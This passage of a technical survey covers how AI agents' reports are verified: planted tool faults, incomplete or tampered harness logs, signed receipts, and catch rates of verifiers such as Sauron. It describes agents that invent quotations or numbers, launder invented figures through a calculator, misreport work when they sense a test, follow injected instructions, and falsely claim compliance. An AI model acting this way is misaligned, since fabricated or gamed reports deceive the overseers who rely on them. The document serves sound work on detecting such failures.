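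With the compulsory check, each model wrongly treated a correct tool result as suspect in only 1 of 31 unaltered runs. The check's perfect score on altered problems is less impressive because the models could do much of this mathematics without tools, whereas an agent cannot work out from the question alone how many documents an archive holds. The fault was also temporary, so in 11 of the 55 altered runs with the check, the agent received the true value by repeating the same call.

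### Checking against the same source

An experiment must control what a repeated call returns to show how much depends on the fault being temporary. Tao and Yin (2026) did this in *When Tools Silently Lie* with agents that analyse small data tables. They left the tables intact and used a program between the agent and its tools to alter the tool outputs. In one example, the table shows that Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the output the agent receives attributes that amount to Store A. Checking whether the amount is reasonable would not reveal the error.

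On 118 tasks, altering a tool result lowered the success rates of three GPT-based agents by 26 to 39 percentage points. The full effect is probably larger, because in 14% to 26% of those runs the agent never received an altered result.

Tao and Yin then gave an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt at the same tasks. They altered only the first relevant result, so the agent could read correct data on its second attempt.

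| Procedure | Tasks solved despite the altered result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist of common errors | 97% |
| Second attempt that never sees the first answer | 100% |

Starting afresh scored higher than checking in the table, perhaps because the first answer influences the second, but the automatic scoring may be responsible for much of the difference. On 20 tasks, ten from the original collection and ten new, the scoring program gave the plain check 80%, while human annotators gave both the plain check and a fresh attempt 100%. The evidence that a second look at correct data helps is stronger than the evidence that one procedure is better than the other.

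In a further experiment, agents answered 24 questions about three public datasets. A second stage then either attempted each question afresh or reviewed the first answer, with two runs per question for each procedure. When the second stage received correct data, fresh attempts were right in all 48 runs and reviews in 47 of 48. When Tao and Yin altered every relevant value, neither procedure was right in any of its 48 runs, and the reviewing agents had no correct data with which to detect a false first answer.

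The team also tested longer runs in which the alterations continued at random. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the scoring program found that the agent made a relevant check after receiving altered data and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check also returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the program could identify the correct answer in that data in only one run, so there is little sign that agents often saw the right answer and ignored it.

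These results are relevant to any verifier that can call tools. Tao and Yin distinguish between making a new call and consulting a new source, such as a different table or authority. A new call can expose a one-time fault or one introduced between the database and the agent, but not an error in the database itself. None of the 133 tasks in the full collection offered an independent source, so even a successful check in this study could not have ruled out an error in the original tables.

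### Checking how the agent reached its answer

A verifier can also check the agent's actions instead of its figures. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) studied agents at the chipmaker Infineon that extract values from datasheets, which list the specifications of electronic components. They use *fidelity* to mean that an extracted value matches the datasheet. During development, one model passed the fidelity check on every claim without opening a datasheet. A setting meant to guarantee well-formed answers had blocked its tool calls, and the model had supplied the right values from elsewhere, along with invented quotations. A person found the problem by reading the log of tool calls.

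Ye and Lin wrote two rules that detect such runs automatically without using the answer. The first flags a run if the agent made no call to navigate the datasheet. The second flags a run if the agent navigated the datasheet but never searched its text or extracted a table.

To test the rules, the team ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each of 25 claims, once without the navigation tools and once without the tools for searching text and extracting tables. In all 50 runs, they set the answer to a value they knew would pass the fidelity check. Fidelity scoring caught none of the 50 planted failures, while the two rules caught all of them and flagged none of 207 ordinary runs.

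Both the 0 and the 50 follow from the design. Ye and Lin put in values that would pass fidelity scoring and removed exactly the tools whose absence the rules detect. They acknowledge that the rules' recall is "by construction". The test confirms that the rules work as written, but it does not measure how many other failures they would catch. The absence of false alarms is more informative, although the 207 runs cover only 25 claims. Ye and Lin calculate that as many as 11% of claims could still produce a false alarm.

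They also tested a failure that the rules were not designed to catch. They did another 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. In half of them, every tool call returned text from an unrelated motor driver's datasheet. In the other half, every call returned nothing. The agents declined to answer in 92 runs and gave a wrong value in the other 8. The rules could not detect any of these because the agents had made all the expected calls.

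Six of the eight wrong answers were accurate readings of the decoy datasheet. In one, Claude was asked for the operating temperature of a light sensor and copied a row from the motor driver's table. A verifier with the same tool output would find that the row supports the answer. Searching the right datasheet for the agent's quotation could catch the error, since none of the 11 quotations the team saved from the decoy runs appeared there. The agents' frequent refusals are encouraging, but a motor driver is easy to tell apart from a light sensor. The datasheet for an earlier version of the same sensor would probably fool them more often.

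The correct datasheet can still contain errors, and Ye and Lin could check a few claims against physical measurements. A test chamber with several pressure sensors gave a reading of 945.285 hectopascals, within the operating range in the datasheet. They then altered the datasheet's limit in steps until the reading fell outside the range. The agent's answers passed the fidelity check throughout. The result of the physical check changed from pass to inconclusive to fail, depending on whether the gap between the reading and the limit exceeded the measurement uncertainty of 0.080 hectopascals.

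Such checks are rarely available. The chamber could settle only 2 of the 37 claims in the study. Some of the others would have required a different supply voltage, and others a trusted reference instrument. Without a reference, two pressure sensors that agree could both be wrong.

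## Records that are incomplete or altered

A verifier can also make mistakes when every tool has returned the right value, because the record may not match the run. The record is a log saved by the *harness*, the program that runs the agent. Harnesses drop or shorten parts of the log for ordinary engineering reasons, and an incomplete log can look complete.

### What goes missing

A gap in the record can make a true claim look invented or hide a false one. In the bicycle-hire example, if the harness never saved the query's output, the figure of 11.4 minutes would look invented even though the agent copied it correctly. Suppose instead that the agent ran a second query on a repaired database, got the true median of 12.6, and reported 11.4 anyway. If the log contained only the first output, a verifier would find the report fully supported.

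Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, compared the logs of five harnesses for coding agents with a separate log of what passed between harness and model. They found several kinds of gap:

- *Dropped tool calls.* SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the refusal. It also discards calls with an argument it doesn't recognise. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 calls were missing, in 19 of 28 runs. The refused calls never ran, so no result was lost, but the log understates what the agent tried.
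- *Shortened outputs.* Cline cut some tool outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but saved the full text. A verifier could then find support for a figure in a passage the agent never received. In other runs, cline's log held a shortened copy of a long file, so a figure the agent had copied correctly could look absent.
- *Unsaved summaries.* When a conversation gets long, a harness may have the model summarize the earlier part and continue from the summary. Aider kept some of these summaries only in memory. If a summary garbles a number, the log shows a correct output and a wrong report, with nothing to explain the difference.
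- *Missing endings.* If a run crashes or reaches its time limit, the last message may never reach the log.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes addressing the problem with summaries by having the harness log each time it compresses the conversation, merges stored memories or returns to an earlier state.

Sometimes nobody keeps the log. For 12,673 of the 33,583 runs that Gurram scored, only the final answer and the number of steps survived, so Gurram could check the values in the answer but not the calls behind them. On 1,040 runs scored both ways, the answer-only check accepted 49.4% and the full check 41.5%, so about one in six answers that passed the answer-only check had a fault that could be found only in the log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing, redacted or detached logs as a normal condition of deployment. It describes signals that can show which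 agent wrote which part of a joint text, but these signals cannot recover lost tool outputs.

### Whether a reader notices

Dai and colleagues also deliberately altered records. They used five harnesses, three of them products for programmers (aider, cline and opencode) and two from research (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Each harness ran fourteen software-repair tasks twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs in total.

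A script then copied each suitable record and made one alteration to the copy. This was an omission (deleting a message, tool call or output), a rewrite (changing one of these, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one) or a fabrication (adding an entry for something that never happened). The script's first version left traces such as duplicate identifiers, and Sonnet 5 could pick out the altered copy in 84% of side-by-side comparisons. The team repaired the script until that rate fell to 57.5%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

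This produced 115 pairs of clean and altered records. Three models and a panel of people judged single copies without being told whether they were clean or altered.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| People (majority of three) | 36.5% | 9.6% |

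Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five clean records. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate leaves Gemini and Sonnet 5 tied at 43.5 points. The team had replaced repeated text in the records with placeholders, which raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten points.

Omissions were harder to notice than fabrications. Sonnet 5 flagged 39% of the copies with an omission and 66% of those with a fabrication; DeepSeek flagged 22% and 80%.

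In a further test, the harness falsified the log during the run. The team changed aider so that in 14 runs it left the model's reply out of the log, and in 14 others it added a paragraph claiming that the agent had rerun every test and all had passed. They also added a *hash chain* to aider, a running fingerprint that reveals any later edit to a log. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because it protects whatever the harness wrote, even if it was false.

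When the team asked Sonnet 5 whether these records were faithful, it flagged all 14 that had the added paragraph. It also flagged 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply, but it flagged 5 of 13 faithful records too, so it could barely distinguish records with omissions from faithful ones. When the team asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet 5 quoted the added paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times.

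The models also overstated how much of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words. They put the share at 87% to 96% of the passages they cited, but it was actually 41% to 69%, depending on the model. A verifier's claim that tool output confirms a statement therefore needs to be checked too. Dai and colleagues did this with a program that finds each quoted passage in the record and labels its source.

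### A second log outside the harness

Comparing two logs is a much better way to find missing or altered entries than reading one carefully. Dai and colleagues put a separate program between the harness and the model to record every request and reply in a *ledger*, along with each process the harness started and each file it changed. The harness has omitted any message that appears only in the ledger, and has added or changed any message that appears only in its own record.

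| Model driving the runs | How the program read the records | Alterations found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Clean original at hand | 98 of 115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One record alone | 109 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | One record alone, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 |
| GPT-5.5, cline and opencode | One record alone, rules fixed beforehand | 52 of 56 |

The first two rows come from different records, so they don't show that having the original makes detection worse. In the first test, 15 of the 17 misses were in SWE-agent's records, where the team had run only one of the two comparisons. On the DeepSeek records, the check for added or changed entries found the same entries with and without the original. The result in the last row is less certain because the script the team had registered for opencode's omissions found only 3 of 8. The team found the other 5 after decoding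 the files differently.

The false alarm rate of the check for added or changed entries depends on its list of exceptions, since every harness writes some text that never goes to the model. With only the exceptions named in advance, the check flagged 37 of 115 clean DeepSeek records. After the team read those records and added more exceptions, it flagged 1. On the GPT-5.5 runs, which are the better test, it flagged none of 140 clean records.

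The team also compared 365 unaltered records with the ledger, and 33 (9%) contained a gap or a mislabelled entry that would mislead a reader. These included 31 of the 84 SWE-agent records and two from aider, so the risk depends mostly on the harness. The true count is slightly higher, because the check missed four more SWE-agent records that lacked a call.

If the harness changes a tool output before the model sees it, the false version goes into both logs. Dai and colleagues tried this with failed tests that the harness reported as passed. The ledger exposed all 11 cases because it also kept each program's exit code, which signals success or failure. These results may not carry over to a research agent's figures. An exit code would not reveal a changed number, since a query that returns 11.4 and one that returns 13.9 both finish successfully.

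Few verifiers could use a ledger today. Dai and colleagues audited the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

### Signed tool receipts

A receipt protects a single tool result instead of the whole log. Gurram cites NabaOS, the receipt system mentioned earlier, as one of the closest precedents for measuring made-up tool calls. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes how it works:

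1. The model requests a tool, and the *runtime*, the software that executes the agent's tool calls, runs it.
2. The runtime creates a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output. It adds a hash of the input and one of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.
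4. The model gets the tool output and the receipt's ID. It writes its answer and tags each claim with the ID it relies on and the kind of claim, such as direct tool output or inference.
5. A checker looks up each ID, validates the signature, and compares the claim with the counts and facts on the receipt.
6. The user sees the answer with a label showing how far the receipts support it.

If the model invents a call, no receipt matches the ID it cites. If the tool found three emails and the answer mentions five, the counts differ.

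In the format Basu prints, the signature covers the ID, tool name, hashes and time, but not the count or the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. To be safe, a checker would have to recompute the count and the facts from the saved output.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 clean ones, in four languages.

| Planted error | Caught |
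|---|---|
| Tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall catch rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. The 91% doesn't match the table, where the catch rates for the six kinds of error average 87%. Each kind had 200 cases, so the overall rate should equal that average. The tools were simulated, and Basu planted the errors by editing correct answers, so agents' own mistakes may be harder to catch.

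A valid receipt shows that the runtime ran a specific tool on a specific input and recorded a specific output. The output may still be wrong, as with any check against tool output, and the report may misdescribe it. For example, the receipt for the bicycle query would still be valid if the report gave the South's 13.9 minutes as the North's.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, therefore test the receipt and the claim separately. Their receipt ties the exact words of a claim to a passage in the source and to the steps of the run that produced it. It caught 99% of cases in which a genuine receipt was attached to a different claim, compared with 18% for a citation and a separate log.

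The program also rejected all 144 receipts that the team had damaged, for example by changing a quotation or the order of events. But it accepted all 16 misleading claims that came with intact receipts. It counted a claim as supported if at least half the claim's words appeared in the source, and the team had written these claims to satisfy that rule. A stricter rule, which checks for conflicts between claim and source, still accepted 7% of unsupported claims in another test.

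The reliability of a receipt also depends on who holds the signing key. In NabaOS the runtime holds it, so whoever controls the runtime can sign a false receipt. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) signs receipts in a separate process and provides no function for signing the model's own prose, but the operator would normally run that process too. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt with its own key, which neither the agent nor its operator has. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that nobody can alter without detection.

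Figuera names several weaknesses. An agent that makes no call leaves no receipt, a service may collude with the operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Until most services issue them, a missing receipt doesn't prove that the agent invented the call. These receipts also hold only hashes of the input and output, so a verifier can use them to confirm that a saved output is unchanged, but not to recover one that the harness lost.

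### Numbers that only a tool can register

Another design controls which numbers the agent may report. DREAMS, a University of Michigan system that runs materials simulations, sometimes invented results in its early versions or worked them out without a tool. According to the university's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, every tool result now becomes an *artifact*, and only a tool call can create one. The artifact stores the value, the tool and its settings, the agent's reasons for those settings, and references to any earlier artifacts it came from. Each artifact has a unique ID, and the agent must cite an artifact's ID for every number in the report.

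In the bicycle example, the query would register 11.4, so an agent reporting 12.1 would have no matching artifact to cite. The agent must also do its arithmetic through a tool, so that any total it calculates for the report has its own artifact. To prevent selective reporting, a supervising agent specifies in advance which results the report must include.

An agent can get around the rule by passing an invented number through a calculator tool, which produces a genuine artifact for it. A judge model therefore traces each important setting back to its source. A program first confirms that the source exists and holds the same value, and the judge then checks whether the source is sensible. For example, it should reject as misattributed a setting that cites a test of a different setting.

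The developers tried five models as the judge on 62 legitimate cases and 83 convincing fakes. Claude Fable 5 approved 3 fakes and flagged 1 legitimate case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 1 fake but flagged 10 legitimate cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 7 fakes and flagged 8 legitimate cases. The developers used these same cases to tune the judge's instructions, so the judge will probably do worse on new ones. Their claim that "the agent cannot fabricate results" is too strong, since all five models approved at least one fake.

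## Catch rates across trials, models and task types

Published catch rates for verifiers of agents' work range from 0% to 99%. Much of that spread comes from which errors the researchers used and what they counted as a catch. Researchers either use errors that people have labelled in ordinary reports or plant errors themselves, and both methods can produce misleading rates.

### Errors that people have labelled

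Ordinary reports contain the mistakes that agents make, in their real proportions, but the catch rate can be no more accurate than the labels. When one of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, only 15 of the labels matched. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the original labels probably count some misattributed figures as traceable. A verifier's correct flag on one of those figures would be counted as a false alarm.

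People can also disagree with a verifier about what a requirement means. Sanayei and colleagues tested their verifier, Sauron, on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, with 2,586 criteria that people had graded. Sauron's verdict differed from the human label on 65 criteria. The team reviewed all 65 and found that 62 of the disagreements were about how to read the criterion. For example, one criterion required the report to give a billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave "May 22", which the annotators accepted and Sauron did not.

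The scoring also reverses misses and false alarms for some criteria. These criteria describe bad behaviour, such as changing a subscription without being asked, so "met" means that the agent did something wrong, but the team counted "unmet" as the failure for every criterion. In 14 of the 21 cases scored as missed failures, Sauron had reported a violation where the annotators saw none. The one violation it overlooked was scored as a false alarm. These cases are too few to change the overall result much, but "catch rate" only loosely describes what the 97% on this test measures.

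Natural errors may also be scarce, like the six absent figures among the 211 labelled results from *Into the Unknown*.

### Errors that researchers have planted

A team that plants a fault in a recorded run already knows the right verdict, and it can make as many faults of each kind as it needs. It can also keep a copy of the run without the fault as a control. Running the verifier on both copies shows whether it reacts to the fault or would have flagged the run anyway.

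The drawback is that the researchers choose the errors. If they plant equal numbers of each kind, the overall catch rate gives a rare error as much weight as a common one. Planted errors may also be unusually easy to spot. Sanayei and colleagues rejected a run if another successful call had the same tool name and arguments as the call they wanted to alter, because the duplicate could have satisfied the criterion. For faults involving saved data, they used only distinctive values that appeared exactly once. These rules make the right verdict certain, but they exclude the crowded records in which a misattributed figure is hardest to spot.

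### Thirteen kinds of fault

Sauron separates finding evidence from accepting it:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence.
2. For each group, an investigating model queries the record and the final state, meaning the files and data as they stood when the run ended. It proposes claims and gives the exact location of the evidence for each.
3. An evidence checker fetches that location. It compares exact values by program and sends claims that need interpretation to the isolated model call described earlier. If it cannot retrieve the source, it rejects the claim.
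4. The investigator proposes a verdict, which a further check accepts only if the verified claims support it. Sauron saves those claims with the verdict.

To test it, the team built 637 pairs of runs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault.

| Kind of fault | What is different in the faulty copy |
|---|---|
| Dropped call | A successful tool call and its result are missing |
| Flipped error | A tool returns an error instead of a success |
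| Reordering | A call comes after the agent's final reply |
| Injected claim | The reply claims an action that never happened |
| Evaluation awareness | The agent writes that it cut corners or misreported work because the run looked like a test |
| Prompt injection | A tool output contains a rogue instruction, and the agent follows it |
| Specification gaming | The result exists, but the action that should have produced it is missing |
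| Unauthorized action | The agent sends something to an outsider unasked |
| False compliance claim | The agent denies sending anything, but the record shows that it did |
| Mismatched instruction | The criterion demands the opposite of something the task required |
| State mismatch | A saved value differs from the one reported |
| Silent write failure | A tool reports a saved value that is not there |
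| Blameless failure | A service fails after the agent makes the right call |

Some controls add material to the unaltered run. The control for an injected claim also has a sentence added at the end, but the record supports it, so a verifier can't pass by flagging every reply with an added sentence.

Each kind of fault gets its own score, and the overall score is the average:

```
score for one kind = share of faulty copies judged correctly
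                     − share of clean copies judged incorrectly

overall score = sum of the 13 scores / 13
```

If a verifier abstains or returns no verdict, that counts as an error. It lowers the detection rate if the copy is faulty and raises the false-alarm rate if the copy is clean.

All the verifiers in the next table ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. By default, Gandalf inspects the final state, Archipelago compares the state before and after the run, and Autorubric reads only the agent's reply.

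| Verifier | Detection | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric with the full record | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf with the full record | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

A verifier that answered "met" every time would score 0 on twelve kinds of fault and 1 on blameless failures, where "met" is right for both copies. Its overall score would be 1/13, or 0.08. In their default settings, Archipelago scored about the same and Gandalf slightly higher. Neither had access to the tool calls that many of the faults altered.

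Sauron scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on every kind of fault except reordering. On reordering it scored 0.69, while Autorubric with the full record scored 1.00. The largest gaps were on faults where the record conflicts with the saved data. On state mismatches, Sauron scored 0.90, Gandalf with the full record scored −0.27, and Autorubric with the full record scored −0.94. On silent write failures, they scored 1.00, −0.10 and −0.20, respectively.

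Sanayei and colleagues interpret a negative score to mean that a verifier flagged clean copies more often than faulty ones. Abstentions may better explain Autorubric's negative score, because it could not inspect the saved data. A verifier that answered "cannot tell" on every pair would score −1, whereas one that guessed would average about 0. This scoring rule suits a test that requires a decision on every pair, but it penalises a verifier for abstaining when it lacks evidence.

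Sauron would probably score below 97% on a research report. In each test case, the verifier checked one criterion aimed at the planted fault, such as whether a particular call had succeeded, so it did not have to work out what to look for. Of the 13 kinds of fault, state mismatches are the closest to a wrong figure, and none involves a real number attributed to the wrong experiment.

Sauron's results on TRAIL suggest that an open search is much harder. TRAIL contains 148 real agent runs in which people marked 841 errors, and Sauron had to look for 21 categories of error anywhere in each run. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found an average of 73% of the marked locations in question-answering runs and 43% in software-repair runs. It got both the location and the category right for only 44% and 10%, respectively.

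### Changing the model or the procedure

Sanayei and colleagues also ran Sauron with eight models on the same 2,586 criteria from the personal-assistant runs. Its catch rate ranged from 92% with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to 97% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Grading all 100 runs cost $7.80 with Luna and $297.69 with Sol.

Changing the procedure made a larger difference. The next table compares procedures using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The false-alarm rates are approximate. They are calculated from the published error counts, and they count satisfied criteria that a verifier left undecided as false alarms.

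| Verifier | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | 94% | 4% |
| Archipelago | 92% | 4% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 86% | 60% |
| Autorubric | 83% | 31% |

Agent-as-a-Judge had only a slightly lower catch rate than Archipelago, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the satisfied criteria, which would make it close to useless in practice on these runs.

The team also switched off parts of Sauron and measured the effect on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Without access to the record of tool calls, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81. When Sauron accepted claims without checking them against their sources, F1 fell by only 0.03 and the cost fell by 40%. Access to the record therefore improved F1 much more than checking sources did, at least with a model this capable.

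### When a planted fault is a fair test

A verifier can catch a planted fault only if something in the record contradicts it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens in 1,191 runs of agents working for a simulated shop and airline. In one of its four faults, the agent asks a tool to change a flight booking, and the tool reports success without changing it. The agent can discover this by looking up the booking again, but it isn't required to.

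The team counts evidence as contradicting a false statement only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the statement and concerns the same item and request. The planted change must not have affected the evidence, and the evidence must be enough to refute the statement using only what the agent can know. The team included a fault only after showing that an agent could obtain such evidence through its ordinary tools before relying on the false value.

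Even so, many agents never saw the evidence that the booking had not changed. In the main analysis of the booking fault, agents relied on the false success message in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen the unchanged booking in 17 of these runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. Only the first 17 runs support a claim that agents relied on the message despite evidence against it.

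The same problem can distort comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted the false message in all 30 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in one of 29. But DeepSeek never saw the unchanged booking, while Luna always saw it before relying on the message, so the test exposed a difference in how often the agents checked, not in how readily they accept false messages.

A verifier reads the record after the run, so whether the evidence is there at all matters more than whether the agent saw it early or late. He et al. tested this with several automated judges, including an adapted version of AgentRx, a program that diagnoses failed runs. AgentRx had to decide whether the agent had relied on the planted fault. Its catch rate was 93% when the contradicting evidence came before the agent first used the information, 90% when it came later, and 9% when it never came. The overall rate of 82%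 therefore depends as much on the mix of runs as on the judge.

The study also shows a weakness of clean controls. One automated check, which used rules learned from clean data, flagged none of 40 clean runs, so clean controls alone would have given it a false-alarm rate of zero. But it flagged 29 of 32 runs in which the tool had returned false information and the agent had not relied on it, because it detected the tool's fault rather than a mistake by the agent. A test of report verifiers should therefore include runs in which the data was wrong and the agent reported it correctly, for example by saying that two sources disagreed.

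### Running the same test again

The GPT-6 Astra judge in *Into the Unknown* graded every paper four times. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that all four verdicts agreed on 90.0% of criteria, and that the integrity verdict changed between repeats for 11 of the 135 papers.

The 11 unstable papers are only 8% of the 135, but most of the 135 were never close to passing, because they missed several criteria each and a change in one made no difference. Of the 540 individual judgments, 90 were passes on the integrity check. This implies that between 15 and 19 papers passed all four times and that the 11 unstable papers account for the remaining passes. So of the 26 to 30 papers that passed at least once, about two in five also failed at least once. A pass from a single run of the judge is therefore much less reliable than the 8% suggests.

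Switching judges changed the results more than rerunning the same judge did. Claude Opus 5.5, the second judge, passed 12 of 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. They disagreed on eight papers, seven of which Opus 5.5 passed and Astra failed. On the papers that both graded more than once, Opus 5.5's verdicts matched across runs on 98% to 100% of criteria and Astra's on 93% to 99%. The Opus 5.5 figure comes from only four papers.

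Only eight papers were in dispute, so the seven-to-one split could still be chance (p = 0.07 on a simple sign test). The evidence that Opus 5.5 was more lenient is stronger for individual criteria, where the share it marked as failed was 5.4 percentage points lower per paper (p = 0.014).

Running a judge repeatedly shows how much its verdicts vary, but not whether they are right. If it always misreads a certain kind of column heading, it will make the same mistake on every run, and the majority vote will be wrong too.

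An agent may behave differently each time a planted fault is repeated. He and colleagues had three of their agents attempt the same cases up to three times. In 11 of 89 combinations of agent and case, the contradicting evidence appeared at different stages in different runs, or appeared in only some runs. Because repeated runs do not give a verifier the same test, a team that wants to measure the verifier's own variation has to save one run and give the verifier that record each time.

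### How little a few trials show

If a developer plants five errors and the verifier catches three, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. A verifier with a true catch rate of 14.7% would catch three or more of the five errors 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 94.7% would catch three or fewer 2.5% of the time. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

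| Errors caught | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| 300 of 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% |

The same calculation can be applied to published figures. When Opus 5.5 checked single numbers, it caught 28 of 47 misattributed ones, which gives an interval of 44% to 74%. It caught all six absent ones, but with so few cases the interval is 54% to 100%. Even if Sauron caught all 49 faults of one kind, its true catch rate for that kind could be as low as 93%.

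These intervals assume that trials are independent. Testing the same planted error five times shows how often the verifier catches that error, but it tells us little about how often the verifier would catch others.

### From one figure to a whole report

A verifier's catch rate for single claims can be a misleading measure of how well it protects a whole report. If a report contains three false figures and the verifier independently has a 60% chance of catching each, it has a 22% chance (0.6³) of catching all three and a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of catching at least one.

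| Catch rate per figure | All of 3 caught | At least 1 of 3 caught | All of 10 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 94% | 0.6% |
| 87% | 66% | 99.8% | 25% |
| 97% | 91% | More than 99.9% | 74% |

A verifier with a 60% catch rate could therefore be quite good at identifying reports that need attention but very bad at finding all the errors in them. The 94% is the relevant number if a single flag leads someone to recheck every figure, and the 22% is relevant if they correct only the flagged figures.

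Both numbers assume the verifier's misses are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the agent in the bicycle-hire example swapped the rows for the North and the South, then reported three figures for the North. All three are wrong for the same reason, so a verifier that misses the swap in one sentence will probably miss it in the others. In the extreme case, where it catches either all three or none, both probabilities are 60%, so the chance of at least one warning falls from 94% to 60%.

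Unfaithful claims tend to occur together. In Yang and colleagues' test of FaithDetector, coding reports contained about 1.2 unfaithful claims on average. If these had been spread at random, about three reports in ten would have contained none. In the full sample, 63% contained none and 13% contained three or more. This is partly because longer reports have more claims to get wrong. To calculate the uncertainty in FaithDetector's lead over the open question, the team resampled whole reports so that it did not treat claims from the same report as independent.

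Rerunning a verifier has the same limitation. Four independent checks that each catch 60% of false figures would together catch 97%, but four runs of one model on the same evidence are far from independent.

### Ten false figures among two hundred

Take a report with 200 figures, of which 10 are false, and a verifier with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. On average, it would produce this result:

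| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| True figures | 5.7 | 184.3 | 190 |

The verifier flags about 12 figures, and only six of them are false, even though the false-alarm rate sounds low. Checking those 12 still finds many more errors than checking 12 figures at random. But four of the 188 figures that the verifier accepts are also false. An accepted figure has about a 2% chance of being false, down from 5% before the check, which may still be too high if an important decision depends on it.

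With Sauron's catch rate of 97% and false-alarm rate of 2%, a verifier would raise about 13 or 14 flags on the same report, 72% of them correct, and would miss 0.3 false figures on average. Nobody has shown that a verifier achieves those rates on misattributed figures in research reports.

### Which catch rates can be compared

The next table brings together the main catch rates, including several from earlier sections.

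| Verifier | Errors it had to catch | What the researchers counted | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Planted faults in an assistant's runs | Altered runs, with one criterion each | 97% | 2% |
| Sauron | Failures in an assistant's ordinary runs | Criteria | 97% | 2% |
| Sauron | Errors in real runs from TRAIL | Marked places in the record | 73% in question answering, 43% in software repair | Not measured |
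| FaithDetector | Unfaithful statements in coding reports | Claims | 87% | 2% |
| Open question to the same model | Unfaithful statements in coding reports | Claims | 60% | 4% |
| Opus 5.5 with three entries | Misattributed numbers in papers | Numbers | 60% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5 with three entries | Absent numbers in papers | Numbers | 6 of 6 | 5% |
| Rule-based checker, flagging all uncertified numbers | Unsupported numbers in papers | Numbers | 87% | 51% |
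| Universal Verifier | Failed tasks on websites | Whole runs | 92% to 99% | 31% to 32% |
| Adapted AgentRx | Reliance on planted false data | Whole runs | 9% to 93% | 21% on clean runs, 53% on runs where the agent avoided the fault |
| NabaOS | Planted errors in answers | Answers | 78% to 94% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Planted changes to agents' logs | Whole logs | 49% | 5% |
| Jeffries' three verifiers | False answers based on incomplete search, count or page information | Answers | 0 of 90 | Not measured |

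Catch rates are safest to compare between methods tested on the same material. FaithDetector and the open-question method used the same model on the same claims, so the gap between their catch rates (87% and 60%) comes from the difference in procedure. Opus 5.5 and the rule-based checker were tested on the same numbers, but their false-alarm rates differ too much to rank them by catch rate alone.

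Catch rates for whole runs can't be compared directly with catch rates for single claims. A verifier that catches 60% of false figures would flag 94% of reports with three false figures, if its misses were independent. So the Universal Verifier's 92% on failed runs and Opus 5.5's 60% on misattributed numbers don't show which is better at finding errors.

Comparisons between kinds of task are even less certain, because the studies also differed in model, evidence and instructions. Sauron's two results on TRAIL come closest to isolating the task, because they used the same model and procedure. But there were only 31 software-repair runs. In those runs, GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model, located 57% of the marked places, compared with 43% for Sol, so a difference between tasks measured with one model may not hold for another.

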